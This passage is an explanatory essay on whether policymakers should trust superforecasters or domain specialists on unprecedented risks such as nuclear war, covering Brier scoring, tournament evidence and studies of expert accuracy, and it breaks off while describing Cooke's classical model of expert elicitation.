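# When policymakers should defer to calibrated generalists over domain specialists on new risks

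## Who are the calibrated generalists and the domain specialists, and what makes a risk new?

Governments have to prepare for disasters that have happened rarely or never, and the probabilities they plan with come mostly from human judgment. Some of these judgments come from specialists, who have spent years studying the danger or working on it professionally. Since the 2010s, some have also come from generalist forecasters, who have no special training in the danger but have estimated probabilities for many other events and had their accuracy checked against the outcomes. The two groups disagree widely on some of the gravest risks.

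Nuclear war is an example. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 forecasters with proven records how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median answer was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the forecasters.

Suppose a defence minister has both figures and a proposal that would cut the risk by a tenth. At the question's minimum of 10 million deaths, the proposal saves 50,000 lives on average if the specialists are right and 10,000 if the forecasters are. Waiting will not settle who is right, because both groups think a peaceful 2045 very likely, at 95% and 99%, and peace would be little evidence for either. The minister has to decide how far to believe each group on other grounds. A natural place to start is how people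 came to be in each group.

### How people enter each group

A calibrated generalist is a forecaster who has no special training in the subject but whose stated probabilities have matched outcomes over many scored questions. The label depends on the question, so a chemist with a good record of forecasting elections is a generalist about elections and a specialist about nerve agents.

Researchers have studied superforecasters far more than any other kind of calibrated generalist. They emerged from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded from 2011 to 2015. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), the tournament drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions on matters such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Five university teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists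 Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the forecasters were selected. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, so "generalist" here does not mean an average member of the public. The first year began with 2,246 people and had 85 scored questions. The researchers then put the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, into five elite groups of twelve.

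Someone finishes in the top 2% even in a coin-tossing contest, so the second year was the real test of skill. If the 60 had reached the top by luck, their scores would have fallen back toward the average, but they beat every other group by a wide margin. Some of that margin may have come from being able to argue with each other and from working much harder, since they made 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in the ordinary teams. The result therefore shows that selected people stay accurate under good conditions, but it does not fully show that their accuracy is a fixed personal trait.

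*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters were highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on a wide array of topics. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and in the next. About 70% of superforecasters kept the status from year to year, according to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*. The top-2% cutoff for superforecasters is a convention. One contributor to the forum thread *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* doubts that accuracy jumps at that point, but agrees that a fairly stable group outperformed for several years.

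According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, some of the superforecasters who now answer surveys earned the title in the IARPA tournament, which ended in 2015. The others were certified by Good Judgment Inc, a company that runs open tournaments and certifies a small number of participants. Anyone with the resources can select superforecasters in a similar way. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise starting with thousands of forecasters, posing 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the best 2%. This method works only for questions that resolve that quickly, and questions about nuclear catastrophe take longer.

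Domain specialists are people with professional knowledge of the risk in question, usually without a scored forecasting record. Atanasov and Himmelstein observe that recruiters can find them by reading résumés. For the nuclear study, Williams and colleagues searched professional networks, staff pages and report author lists, and asked each contact to nominate two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. They required five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Of the 239 people who registered interest, 171 qualified and 110 completed the first survey. Although 86% had a relevant postgraduate degree, the most common age band was 20 to 34, so the specialists included many people early in their careers. Surveys of economists may also set a minimum number of citations or require a post in a highly ranked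 department. None of the criteria above measures how accurately a specialist forecasts.

One person can be both a calibrated generalist and a domain specialist, because the two labels rest on different evidence. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, Institute for Progress, 2023) cites a project on 217 infectious disease forecasting problems, in which experts who were also experienced forecasters did best. Those experts had volunteered to forecast, so they may not be typical of their profession. The essay also argues that an outsider can find the best forecaster by looking up scores but has no comparable way to find the best expert. Even if the best expert in a field beats the average forecaster, policymakers may therefore have to choose between an excellent forecaster and an average expert.

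### What a forecasting score measures

A calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. The Brier score, a broader measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25, which *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI forecasting systems, associates with an uninformed forecaster.

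Suppose Anna and Boris forecast five dangers that a government might worry about in a single year: a bank failure, a coup in a neighbouring country, a cholera outbreak, a dam breach and a border clash. Anna gives each a 20% chance and Boris gives each 1%. Only the border clash happens. Each forecast is scored by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Anna scores 0.04 on each of the four events that do not happen and 0.64 on the clash, for an average of 0.16. Boris scores almost zero on the four and 0.98 on the clash, for an average of 0.196. Boris is nearly right on four of the five questions but still has the worse average, because squaring the gap makes confident mistakes count heavily.

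Anna is perfectly calibrated on this tiny sample, since one in five of the things she called 20% likely came about. But she told the government nothing about which danger to prepare for. Clara, who gave 10% to the four that did not happen and 80% to the clash, helped far more. Mellers and colleagues use a standard way of splitting the score that brings this out:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

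Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster states and the observed frequencies of the events. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that do not. Variability depends only on how common the events are, so here it is 0.16 for every forecaster.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
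|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% on all five | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Boris | 1% on all five | 0.036 | 0 | 0.196 |
| Clara | 10% on four, 80% on the clash | 0.016 | 0.160 | 0.016 |

Clara's calibration is worse than Anna's, but her score is ten times better. Five questions are far too few to tell skill from luck, so the tournaments used about a hundred a year. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters in these tournaments were better calibrated than the trained ordinary teams, and that much of their lead over everyone else came from resolution. The superforecasters' scores averaged 0.125 on forecasts from a question's first week and 0.035 on forecasts from its last, compared with 0.20 and 0.08 for the trained teams.

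Those four figures are half the published ones. Much of the tournament literature adds the squared gaps for "happens" and "does not happen", so its scores run from 0 to 2. The two scales are easy to mix up. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) shows the double sum in a worked example but gives the answer on the 0-to-1 scale.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. But a forecaster who believes 5% and says 1% worsens their expected score by only 0.04², or 0.0016. The score therefore barely separates the minister's two estimates, and a good average on ordinary political questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1% danger from a 5% one.

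### Base rates, reference classes and new risks

Anna's 20% is the kind of number that comes from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The past cases used to calculate it are called the reference class. The Good Judgment Project trained forecasters to look for reference classes before turning to the details of a case. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without an incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72 on that question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. A good method can do worse on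 any single question, so its benefit is visible only over many questions.

For some dangers, nearly everyone accepts the same reference class. Mellers and colleagues put the annual risk that a flood will kill an American at 1 in 8 million, a figure anyone can compute from death records. No such records exist for a war with North Korea, or for a cyberattack that leaves the United States defenceless. Some thinkers have doubted that probabilities apply to such events at all. Others reply that every event is unique in some respect, and that whether a base rate exists depends on how one draws the class. Both views allow that some risks are newer than others. A new risk is a danger with no past cases, or none close enough to give an agreed base rate. Agreement is the most important part of this definition, because analysts can always find some reference class but will choose different ones.

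The Forecasting Research Institute asked Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that have carried a prize since 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them in the 25 years since, which suggests a rate of about 4% a year, or 18% over five years. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prize, around a century on average, which suggests about 1% a year, or 5% over five. Neither estimate was based on any cases of a capable machine working on the problems. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, mostly because of a public remark from the head of Google DeepMind, while the median superforecaster on the same panel gave 20.5%.

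Without an agreed reference class, forecasters with excellent records can give very different estimates. In March 2022, eight such forecasters estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Their estimates ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, a ratio of four million to one. At most one of the eight can have been close to right, and no one could have told which from their past scores.

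### Deferring, weighing and consulting

Policymakers defer to a group when they adopt its probability in place of their own. A minister would plan on 1% if deferring to the superforecasters and 5% if deferring to the specialists. Policymakers give weight to a group when they move their own probability toward the group's without replacing it. A simple average of the two groups' figures gives 3%, and putting nine tenths of the weight on the superforecasters gives 1.4%. Policymakers consult a group when they listen to its reasons and facts, then form a probability without giving the group's number any fixed weight.

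Officials often want consultation most. Leech and Yagudin quote the superforecaster Michael Story, who said that during the COVID-19 pandemic the British adviser Dominic Cummings found explanations of what was going on more useful than forecasts. A health ministry can't learn from a probability how a virus spreads or what would slow it. A minister can therefore defer to generalists on how likely a danger is and still rely on specialists for what to do about it.

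Policymakers also need to specify whom they are deferring to, and "the specialists" is vague because specialists disagree. The 5% is an aggregate forecast, a single probability made from many people's answers, and at least a quarter of the specialists in the nuclear study gave 1% or less. A minister who asks only one specialist may get the same number the superforecasters gave.

Deferring outright to the superforecasters need not mean discarding what the specialists know. Leech and Yagudin point out that good forecasters commonly read specialists' statements before they answer, so the superforecasters' 1% may already reflect the specialists' arguments. If so, averaging it with the specialists' 5% would count those arguments twice. But the superforecasters may also have read the specialists and discounted them too heavily, and on a new risk no resolved question is close enough to show whether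 they did.

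## How have the two groups compared on the same questions?

The most direct way to decide whom to trust is to ask both groups the same questions and compare their scores once the outcomes are known. Researchers have done this less often than the fame of superforecasting suggests. Neither of the two results usually cited in favour of generalists comes from a contest between proven generalists and specialists in the subject of the questions. One is that experts predict no better than dilettantes, and the other is that talented amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by 30%.

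### Experts, dilettantes and chimpanzees

The line about dilettantes goes back to Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over two decades he collected some 28,000 predictions from 284 people who commented on politics for a living, including academics, government officials and journalists, according to Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"*. A typical question offered three outcomes. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives the example of whether economic growth will be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Each expert divided ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely each seemed.

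Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner summarised the results in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat every group of people. Experts' qualifications and access to classified information made no difference to their accuracy, but their style of thinking did. Experts who applied one big idea everywhere did worse than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than random guessing and sometimes beat the simple rule.

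Tetlock asked his experts about regions and topics both inside and outside their own fields, and he called those answering outside their field "dilettantes". Leech and Yagudin, who wrote the Institute for Progress essay, also compiled a review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). In a later note on the review, Leech admitted misremembering Tetlock's book as showing that top generalists match experts. On checking, Leech found that it compared people with doctorates in the area to people with doctorates in something else, and that both did far better than a group of undergraduates. So the finding is that a specialist on Russia, for example, forecast Russian politics no better than a specialist on Latin America did.

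In a 2007 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, meaning random guessers. Tetlock had deliberately left out what he called dumb questions, which Caplan thought experts would have answered well. The fixed menu of answers also helped the random guessers. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that nobody could lose points by predicting that the economy would grow by a million per cent. The objection explains why the experts finished so close to random guessing, but it does much less to explain why they lost to a rule that predicts no change, which Collins considers the proper benchmark.

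The study behind *Expert Political Judgment* included no skilled generalists, because in 2005 nobody had yet identified any. The IARPA tournament later provided a way to find them. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the later data put the old results "in a new light", since they showed that one can spot and cultivate talent. The book is therefore good evidence that a specialist's credentials add little accuracy on hard political questions, but it doesn't show how the same specialists would have done against forecasters with proven records. Tetlock has also objected to people who cite it as a reason to ignore experts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he called its use in the Brexit debate "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

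One of the book's lesser-known findings bears on dangers like nuclear war. According to a chapter summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, experts overpredicted rare events more than dilettantes did. If experts do the same with catastrophes, the nuclear specialists' 5% is probably too high. But the book's rare events were political and economic changes that sometimes happened during the study, so the tendency to overpredict them is only weak evidence about forecasts of an event with no precedent.

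### Where the 30% came from

The IARPA tournament compared the Good Judgment Project with other research teams and a control group of forecasters, so it did not test generalists against specialists. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, across more than 200 questions. That shows the project was better than other ways of organising volunteers.

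The comparison with intelligence analysts used a separate system, a prediction market that US intelligence agencies ran on their classified network from 2010 (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*). People in a prediction market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 for a contract that pays $1 implies a probability of about 60%. The analysts traded in points instead of money. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts before the funding ended in 2020. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the results.

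In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average for analysts who could read secret intercepts. Christian Ruhl, a co-author of a white paper on forecasting, said in a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review that the number came from a leak. Tetlock has put the margin over the analysts' market at 25 or 30 percent, in a remark that AI Impacts quotes. People who want a study to cite use a 2015 one by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official in charge of the tournament, and colleagues. That study cannot be the source of the column because, as the Good Judgment executives Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out, fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when Ignatius wrote.

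Goldstein's team compared the analysts' market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions between the autumn of 2013 and the early summer of 2014. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the project's best method 0.15, which is 34.7% lower. (If Goldstein kept the tournament's 0-to-2 scale, a constant answer of 50% would have earned 0.5.)

The analysts had only a market price to combine their forecasts, while the project's best method, All Surveys Logit, started from a poll in which each person stated a probability. It combined people's latest answers, giving more weight to those with better records, more expertise and better results on psychological tests, and then pushed the combined figure toward 0 or 1. Tetlock explained the last step in the 80,000 Hours interview. If several advisers all say 70% but each relies on different evidence, a leader who hears them all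 should be more confident than 70%. One simple way to make this adjustment is to square the odds, which turns 70% (odds of 7 to 3) into 84% (odds of 49 to 9). On a yes-or-no question scored from 0 to 1, that cuts the penalty from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens and raises it from 0.49 to 0.71 if it does not. The adjustment helps when a group's average is too close to 50%, as it often is when members know different things.

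Goldstein's team also scored the project's forecasters under other arrangements, and the lead depends heavily on which one is used:

| How the project combined its forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm (All Surveys Logit) | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | about 10% better, not statistically significant |
| Simple average | notably worse |

Leech and Yagudin treat the second row as the fair test because both sides used a market. The lead there is less than a third of the headline figure and could be due to chance. They suspect that the same algorithm would have improved the analysts' forecasts a good deal, but no one has polled the analysts and applied it to their answers. They also note that Goldstein's team chose All Surveys Logit as the winner after seeing the results. The team replied that several of the project's other methods came within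 2% of it, so hindsight probably explains little of the gap.

The poll behind All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment has confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. They argue indirectly from the tournament's fourth year, when a superforecaster-only market was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from All Surveys Logit on the same questions. If All Surveys Logit beat the analysts' market by a third and the superforecasters' market matched All Surveys Logit, then superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts on equal terms.

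This argument is reasonable and partly restores the original claim. But it combines two years with different sets of questions, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the groups are equal. The Good Judgment Project had also picked its superforecasters for accuracy, while the agencies had never screened their analysts for it, so some of the gap might close if they did.

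It is also unclear how often the analysts were forecasting within their specialty, because they chose which questions to answer. Ruhl points out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble as a break from work. If many analysts did that, the study compared generalists with and without security clearances.

A closer test of specialists would score the reports they write for policymakers on their assigned subjects. Stastny and Lehner attempted this in 2018. Because the reports did not give numerical forecasts, five analysts who had not worked on them estimated the probabilities they implied, with two or three estimates for a typical report. The market beat those estimates. But the five had written down their own forecasts first, and Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, found that the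 analysts with better personal forecasts also extracted better forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. Their estimates may therefore have reflected their own views as much as the reports. The analysts' own forecasts scored 0.194 against the market's 0.188, a difference that chance easily explains. The study leaves the accuracy of the reports unknown, and specialist judgment usually reaches ministers through such reports.

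### What a review of the studies found

In 2022, Leech and Yagudin were 99% sure that practised forecasters beat the public and 95% sure that they beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts, and thought many of these were poor. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. In others, the experts had aims besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good aggregate forecast. Only one study, an unpublished one on infectious diseases, had compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

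They also put a 33% probability on the bar for becoming a top forecaster being low enough that a specialist could reach it with some basic training and regular forecasting. If that is right, a ministry with good specialists may do better to train them than to replace their judgment with someone else's.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc replied that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters, and that the best results come from using both superforecasters and experts as much as possible, not choosing between them. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but Hatch is right about the evidence. The lack of such research also means that Good Judgment doesn't have the direct comparison its reputation seems to rest on. By 2023, in their essay for the Institute for Progress, Leech and Yagudin had settled on an advantage of 10% or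 more for the best forecasters over experts with no forecasting training. They still called the lead small, and thought that combining sources was likely to beat using any one of them.

### Where specialists did better

The largest tournament of this kind for academics took place during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), 86 teams of scientists forecast monthly values of 12 measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party, and racial and gender bias. The organisers gave the teams and 802 members of the public the same 39 months of past data. They also ran three simple models, including one that extended a straight-line trend.

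Across the 12 measures, the scientists were no more accurate overall than the public. They did better on four (life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of gender bias), but the statistical evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. They beat all three simple models on one measure. Six months later, 120 teams forecast again with fresh data and beat all three models on five measures.

Subject expertise did help among the scientists. Teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the topic they were forecasting, or if a member had entered a forecasting competition before. Both effects were small, each accounting for about 1% or less of the variation in accuracy. The scientists' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Method mattered more, as teams that based their forecasts on past data beat teams that relied on theory or intuition, which did no better than the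 public. Specialist knowledge seems to have helped when it guided how teams used the data, but hardly at all when teams relied on it instead of the data.

This tournament also did not compare scientists with calibrated generalists, because the 802 members of the public were recruited online and had no forecasting records. Calibrated generalists might have beaten both them and the scientists. The pandemic also made the year unusually hard to predict from past data.

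Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Leech and Yagudin describe in their essay, is the best-known case in which government specialists saw a danger before a forecasting crowd did. US intelligence called the risk of an invasion "notable" from early December 2021, and later "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv began, they put the chance of Russian troops entering the city at 15%.

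A single event is weak evidence about forecasting skill, and nobody can score the agencies because they published words instead of numbers. Anyone could join the Metaculus crowd, so its record is not the superforecasters' record. But the case does count against one lesson readers took from the 2013 column, that secret information adds little. An invasion depends on the plans of a few people who have every reason to hide them, and an agency that can see troop orders or overhear officials has evidence that skill with public sources can't replace. When the agencies say they have such evidence, a policymaker has a good reason to move toward their view, even if the same analysts would lose to superforecasters on most other questions.

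## When does subject knowledge improve a forecast?

The agencies that warned of the invasion of Ukraine had evidence that outsiders lacked. Most specialists have no secret evidence, only years of study and practice, and psychologists long disagreed about how much those years improve judgment. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that study and practice improve judgment only under certain conditions.

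### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) is the best-known account of those conditions. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors in professional judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses who made good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition but settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues predict what happens later, and the professional must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

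Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, and researchers who interviewed them identified cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders do not meet the regularity condition, because the price of a share already reflects any public information that would predict it. An environment can be regular even when chance affects the outcomes. Poker players lose many good bets, but good bets still win more often than bad ones, and the players soon see the results.

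The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions in 1992 and found much the same pattern. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts showed real skill, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. People tended to be skilled when outcomes were predictable, when they had experience and good feedback, and when they judged things that stay still, such as soil. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at only some of their tasks, which Kahneman and Klein think is true of most professions. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud, and feeling confident about a task is not a reliable sign of being skilled at it. By the same reasoning, a virologist could be an excellent judge of how a virus infects cells and a poor judge of the chance of a pandemic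 this decade.

Feedback can also mislead. Robin Hogarth, who studies decision making, used the term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. One example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues, without washing hands in between, and so gave them the disease. A good disaster warning, by contrast, may look wrong if it prompts a government to act and the action prevents the disaster.

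Neither specialists nor generalists have had enough feedback on a new risk. Nuclear specialists have not seen enough cases where their warning signs were or were not followed by nuclear war to learn which signs matter. Superforecasters have had feedback on hundreds of questions, but on other subjects. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that many old predictions are too vague to score, so they provide little of the missing feedback.

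Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but people can also reach a forecast by reasoning. An engineer can work out that a bridge will fail under a load it has never carried. The missing feedback is therefore a good reason to distrust a number that either group gives without reasoning, but a much weaker reason to distrust a specialist's explanation of how the danger works.

### Knowing the subject and judging the probability

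Specialists know the mechanisms behind a danger, the current facts and which scenarios are physically or politically possible. Forecasters learn through practice to start from a base rate, turn a sense of danger into an appropriate probability, and revise it as news arrives. Someone can have strong subject knowledge and weak forecasting skills, or the reverse.

In a 1970 experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician, which copied the weight that person gave to each of the 11 test scales, and tried it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Each model used only its clinician's own knowledge but applied it the same way every time. The clinicians had useful knowledge, but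 applying it inconsistently made their judgments less accurate.

Turning knowledge into a probability is especially hard over long periods. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) describe a forecaster who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Some people add up the yearly figures and get 100%, while others leave the figure at 1%. Neither mistake comes from ignorance of nuclear weapons. The researchers also found that people tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period lengthened.

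### Nuclear proliferation and borders, 1988 to 2022

The same study is the best evidence that subject knowledge can improve long-range forecasts. As a side project to *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years. The team scored all the forecasts after the last period ended in 2022.

The participants estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm this with a test explosion. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession or disputes between states. The researchers counted four people as proliferation specialists in 1988 because much of their career had dealt with nuclear weapons, and 11 in 1997 because they had written on the subject. Nine people qualified as border specialists in 1997. The others were the generalists.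 They were highly educated professionals but had not been selected for accuracy, so they were not superforecasters.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Counting the 1988 and 1997 questions separately, the change asked about happened within 25 years for 5 of the 42 proliferation questions and 9 of the 40 border questions. The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale. The "base rate" rows show the score for always forecasting the actual frequency of change, a number nobody could have known in advance.

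| Topic | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation | Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation | Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists did no better than anyone else at forecasts about borders.

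The proliferation specialists' advantage over the generalists was almost entirely in resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well forecasts distinguish the countries to worry about from the rest. Their resolution was 0.046, twice the generalists' 0.023 (higher is better). Their calibration error was practically the same, at 0.002 against 0.003. A policymaker who had checked only calibration would have seen almost no difference between the groups.

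The researchers had also expected specialists to exaggerate the danger that makes their field important, but they found the opposite on proliferation. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of proliferating, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. This goes against the finding in *Expert Political Judgment* that experts overpredict rare events, and is a reason not to discount specialists' warnings automatically.

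Forecasts on both topics became less accurate the further ahead they looked, but error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation. At 25 years, the border forecasters were only slightly better than the base rate, while the proliferation specialists had half the base rate's error. The researchers suggest that accuracy lasts longer where knowledge gives an early advantage. That may be right, but the evidence is a single comparison between two topics.

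The study has other weaknesses. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. All the successful predictions of proliferation concerned just three countries. The significance tests count the same country several times, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The specialists' lead also depends on how history turned out. It would have been slightly larger if Iran had got the bomb, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the generalists put it at 13%. If that had happened before 2007, the specialists' average error on the nuclear war questions would have been 0.85 and the generalists' 0.73. These specialists were less worried than the generalists, whereas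 in the 2024 survey the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, so which group is more worried depends partly on which generalists one asks.

### Why knowledge helped on bombs and not on borders

Daniel Treisman, a political scientist who commented on the study, thinks the difference depends on how regular the causes are. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) summarise and largely accept his argument in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. In his view, outsiders forecast as well as specialists when causes are very regular, and nobody forecasts well when they are very irregular, so subject knowledge helps only in between. Proliferation is such a case because a state needs certain technology and has to want the weapon enough to bear the consequences. Borders change for too many different reasons for subject knowledge to help.

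Poast (2023) argues in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that nuclear programmes are so technical that a well-informed newspaper reader will miss important facts and think a bomb easier to build than it is. This explains the generalists' false alarms, but not why the probabilities they gave for India, Pakistan and North Korea were also too low, at 51% to 54% against the specialists' 71% to 75%. Overrating the ease of building a bomb should have raised those figures.

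Etel Solingen suggests that the generalists may have reasoned that any capable state with dangerous neighbours would want the bomb, and overlooked domestic politics and sanctions. This fits more of the pattern. The generalists gave higher probabilities than the specialists to Saudi Arabia (14% against 6%), Iraq (49% against 37%) and Taiwan (7% against 1%), though slightly lower ones to Germany and Iran. But the simplest explanation may be that the generalists knew less about each country and so kept their estimates closer together.

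The border result may also be weaker evidence about expertise than it seems. Tetlock and colleagues ask how many people claim to know secessionist politics in Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Iraq, Canada and Spain. A specialist on borders in general is not an expert on most individual borders, and a specialist on Sudan might still have forecast Sudan better than the generalists did.

Kahneman and Klein had classed long-term political forecasting with stock picking, as practically impossible, so the proliferation result counts against them on at least one topic. None of the specialists had feedback on 25-year forecasts. They had a well-understood technology and a set of past cases, including countries such as South Africa that had given up their programmes. Tetlock and colleagues think that four questions might reproduce most of the specialists' judgments:

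- Does the state have an active weapons programme?
- Does it believe its existence is under threat?
- Could alliances or treaties reassure it?
- Could pressure or help persuade it to stop?

If so, much of the specialists' advantage was in knowing what to ask, and generalists could get that from a checklist. The researchers propose testing this from 2024 to 2049.

A new risk has no such past cases, but parts of it may resemble proliferation. Whether a small group could make a dangerous pathogen depends on technical steps that a biologist can assess one by one. Predicting whether a government would contain the resulting outbreak is more like forecasting a border dispute. A policymaker might therefore rely on specialists for the technical steps and give their credentials much less weight on the political questions.

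### Testing specialists on questions with known answers

Specialists usually lack a scored record, but a policymaker can create one. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for this in the 1980s called the classical model. It is normally used for uncertain quantities, such as the number of infections next year, rather than yes-or-no events.

An analyst writes two kinds of question. Target questions are those the policymaker needs answered but existing data cannot settle. Seed questions come from the same field and have answers that the specialists don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) imagine a target question about the vaccination rate in 2030. The seed questions, asked in November, are about past rates that an official report will publish in December.

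For each question, specialists usually give three numbers, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The lowest and highest form a 90% range, so about one true answer in ten should fall outside it.

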